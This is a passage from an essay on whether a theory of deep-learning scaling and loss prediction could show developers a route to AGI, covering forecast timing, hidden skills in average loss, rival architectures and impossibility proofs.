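The second reply fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude in November 2026, but it fits less well with the hundreds of open problems that OpenAI's AI solved that autumn. AI already contributes to deep learning theory, and Poggio's 2025 paper lists GPT-5 with Poggio in its byline. But developing a theory of learning requires deciding what to measure and what to simplify, and AI has been less impressive at those decisions than at proving stated theorems.

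For predicting the route to AGI, when the theory arrives matters more than who develops it. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve their ten main open problems within about a decade. Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI in 2030. If both are right, the theory will arrive too late to guide the builders of the first AGI. If AI speeds up the theory, it will probably speed up AGI development too.

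### From a predicted loss to a route

Even a theory that predicted the loss perfectly would leave out much of what a developer wants to know. Suppose a skill matters for only one word in 10,000, and learning it raises the model's chance of guessing that word from 10% to 90%. The loss on those words falls from 2.3 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0002. If the reducible loss is 0.5, the uncertainty in the TinyStories exponent makes the predicted loss after a thousandfold increase in text uncertain by about 0.025, over a hundred times as much. The forecast therefore wouldn't show whether the model had the skill, even if AGI needed it.

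Simon and colleagues compare their theory, learning mechanics, to physics. They compare the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology. They place their own theory farthest from psychology.

A theory of one kind of network also can't show that no better kind exists. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a better kind may exist, because another type of network learns some artificial languages from less text than a transformer does. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text with an exponent of 0.185, but only about 6.5 times as much if the exponent is twice as large. A developer who planned a route to AGI around the first figure could greatly overestimate the text needed if somebody found a method with the larger exponent.

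Theory might be more helpful for ruling methods out. Many theorists suspect that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones. If they are right and someone proved that an infinitely large network of a certain design could never learn a certain skill, developers would know not to spend money enlarging that design to get it. They would have to check that the proof covered the whole system, including any memory or tools they had added, or they could repeat the mistake that readers of *Perceptrons* made.

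Predicting exponents in advance would be an achievement, but it wouldn't show that theory can guide developers to AGI. To show that, theorists would have to describe a new design before anyone had built it and predict both how fast its loss would fall and what it would be able to do. For example, they might predict that its exponent on TinyStories would be 0.25 and that, with a stated amount of text and computation, it would learn a new job over several months without forgetting the old one. Developers would then build it and check. If the exponent was right but the skill never appeared, the theory would be good for budgeting training runs but wouldn't help developers choose which method to try next.
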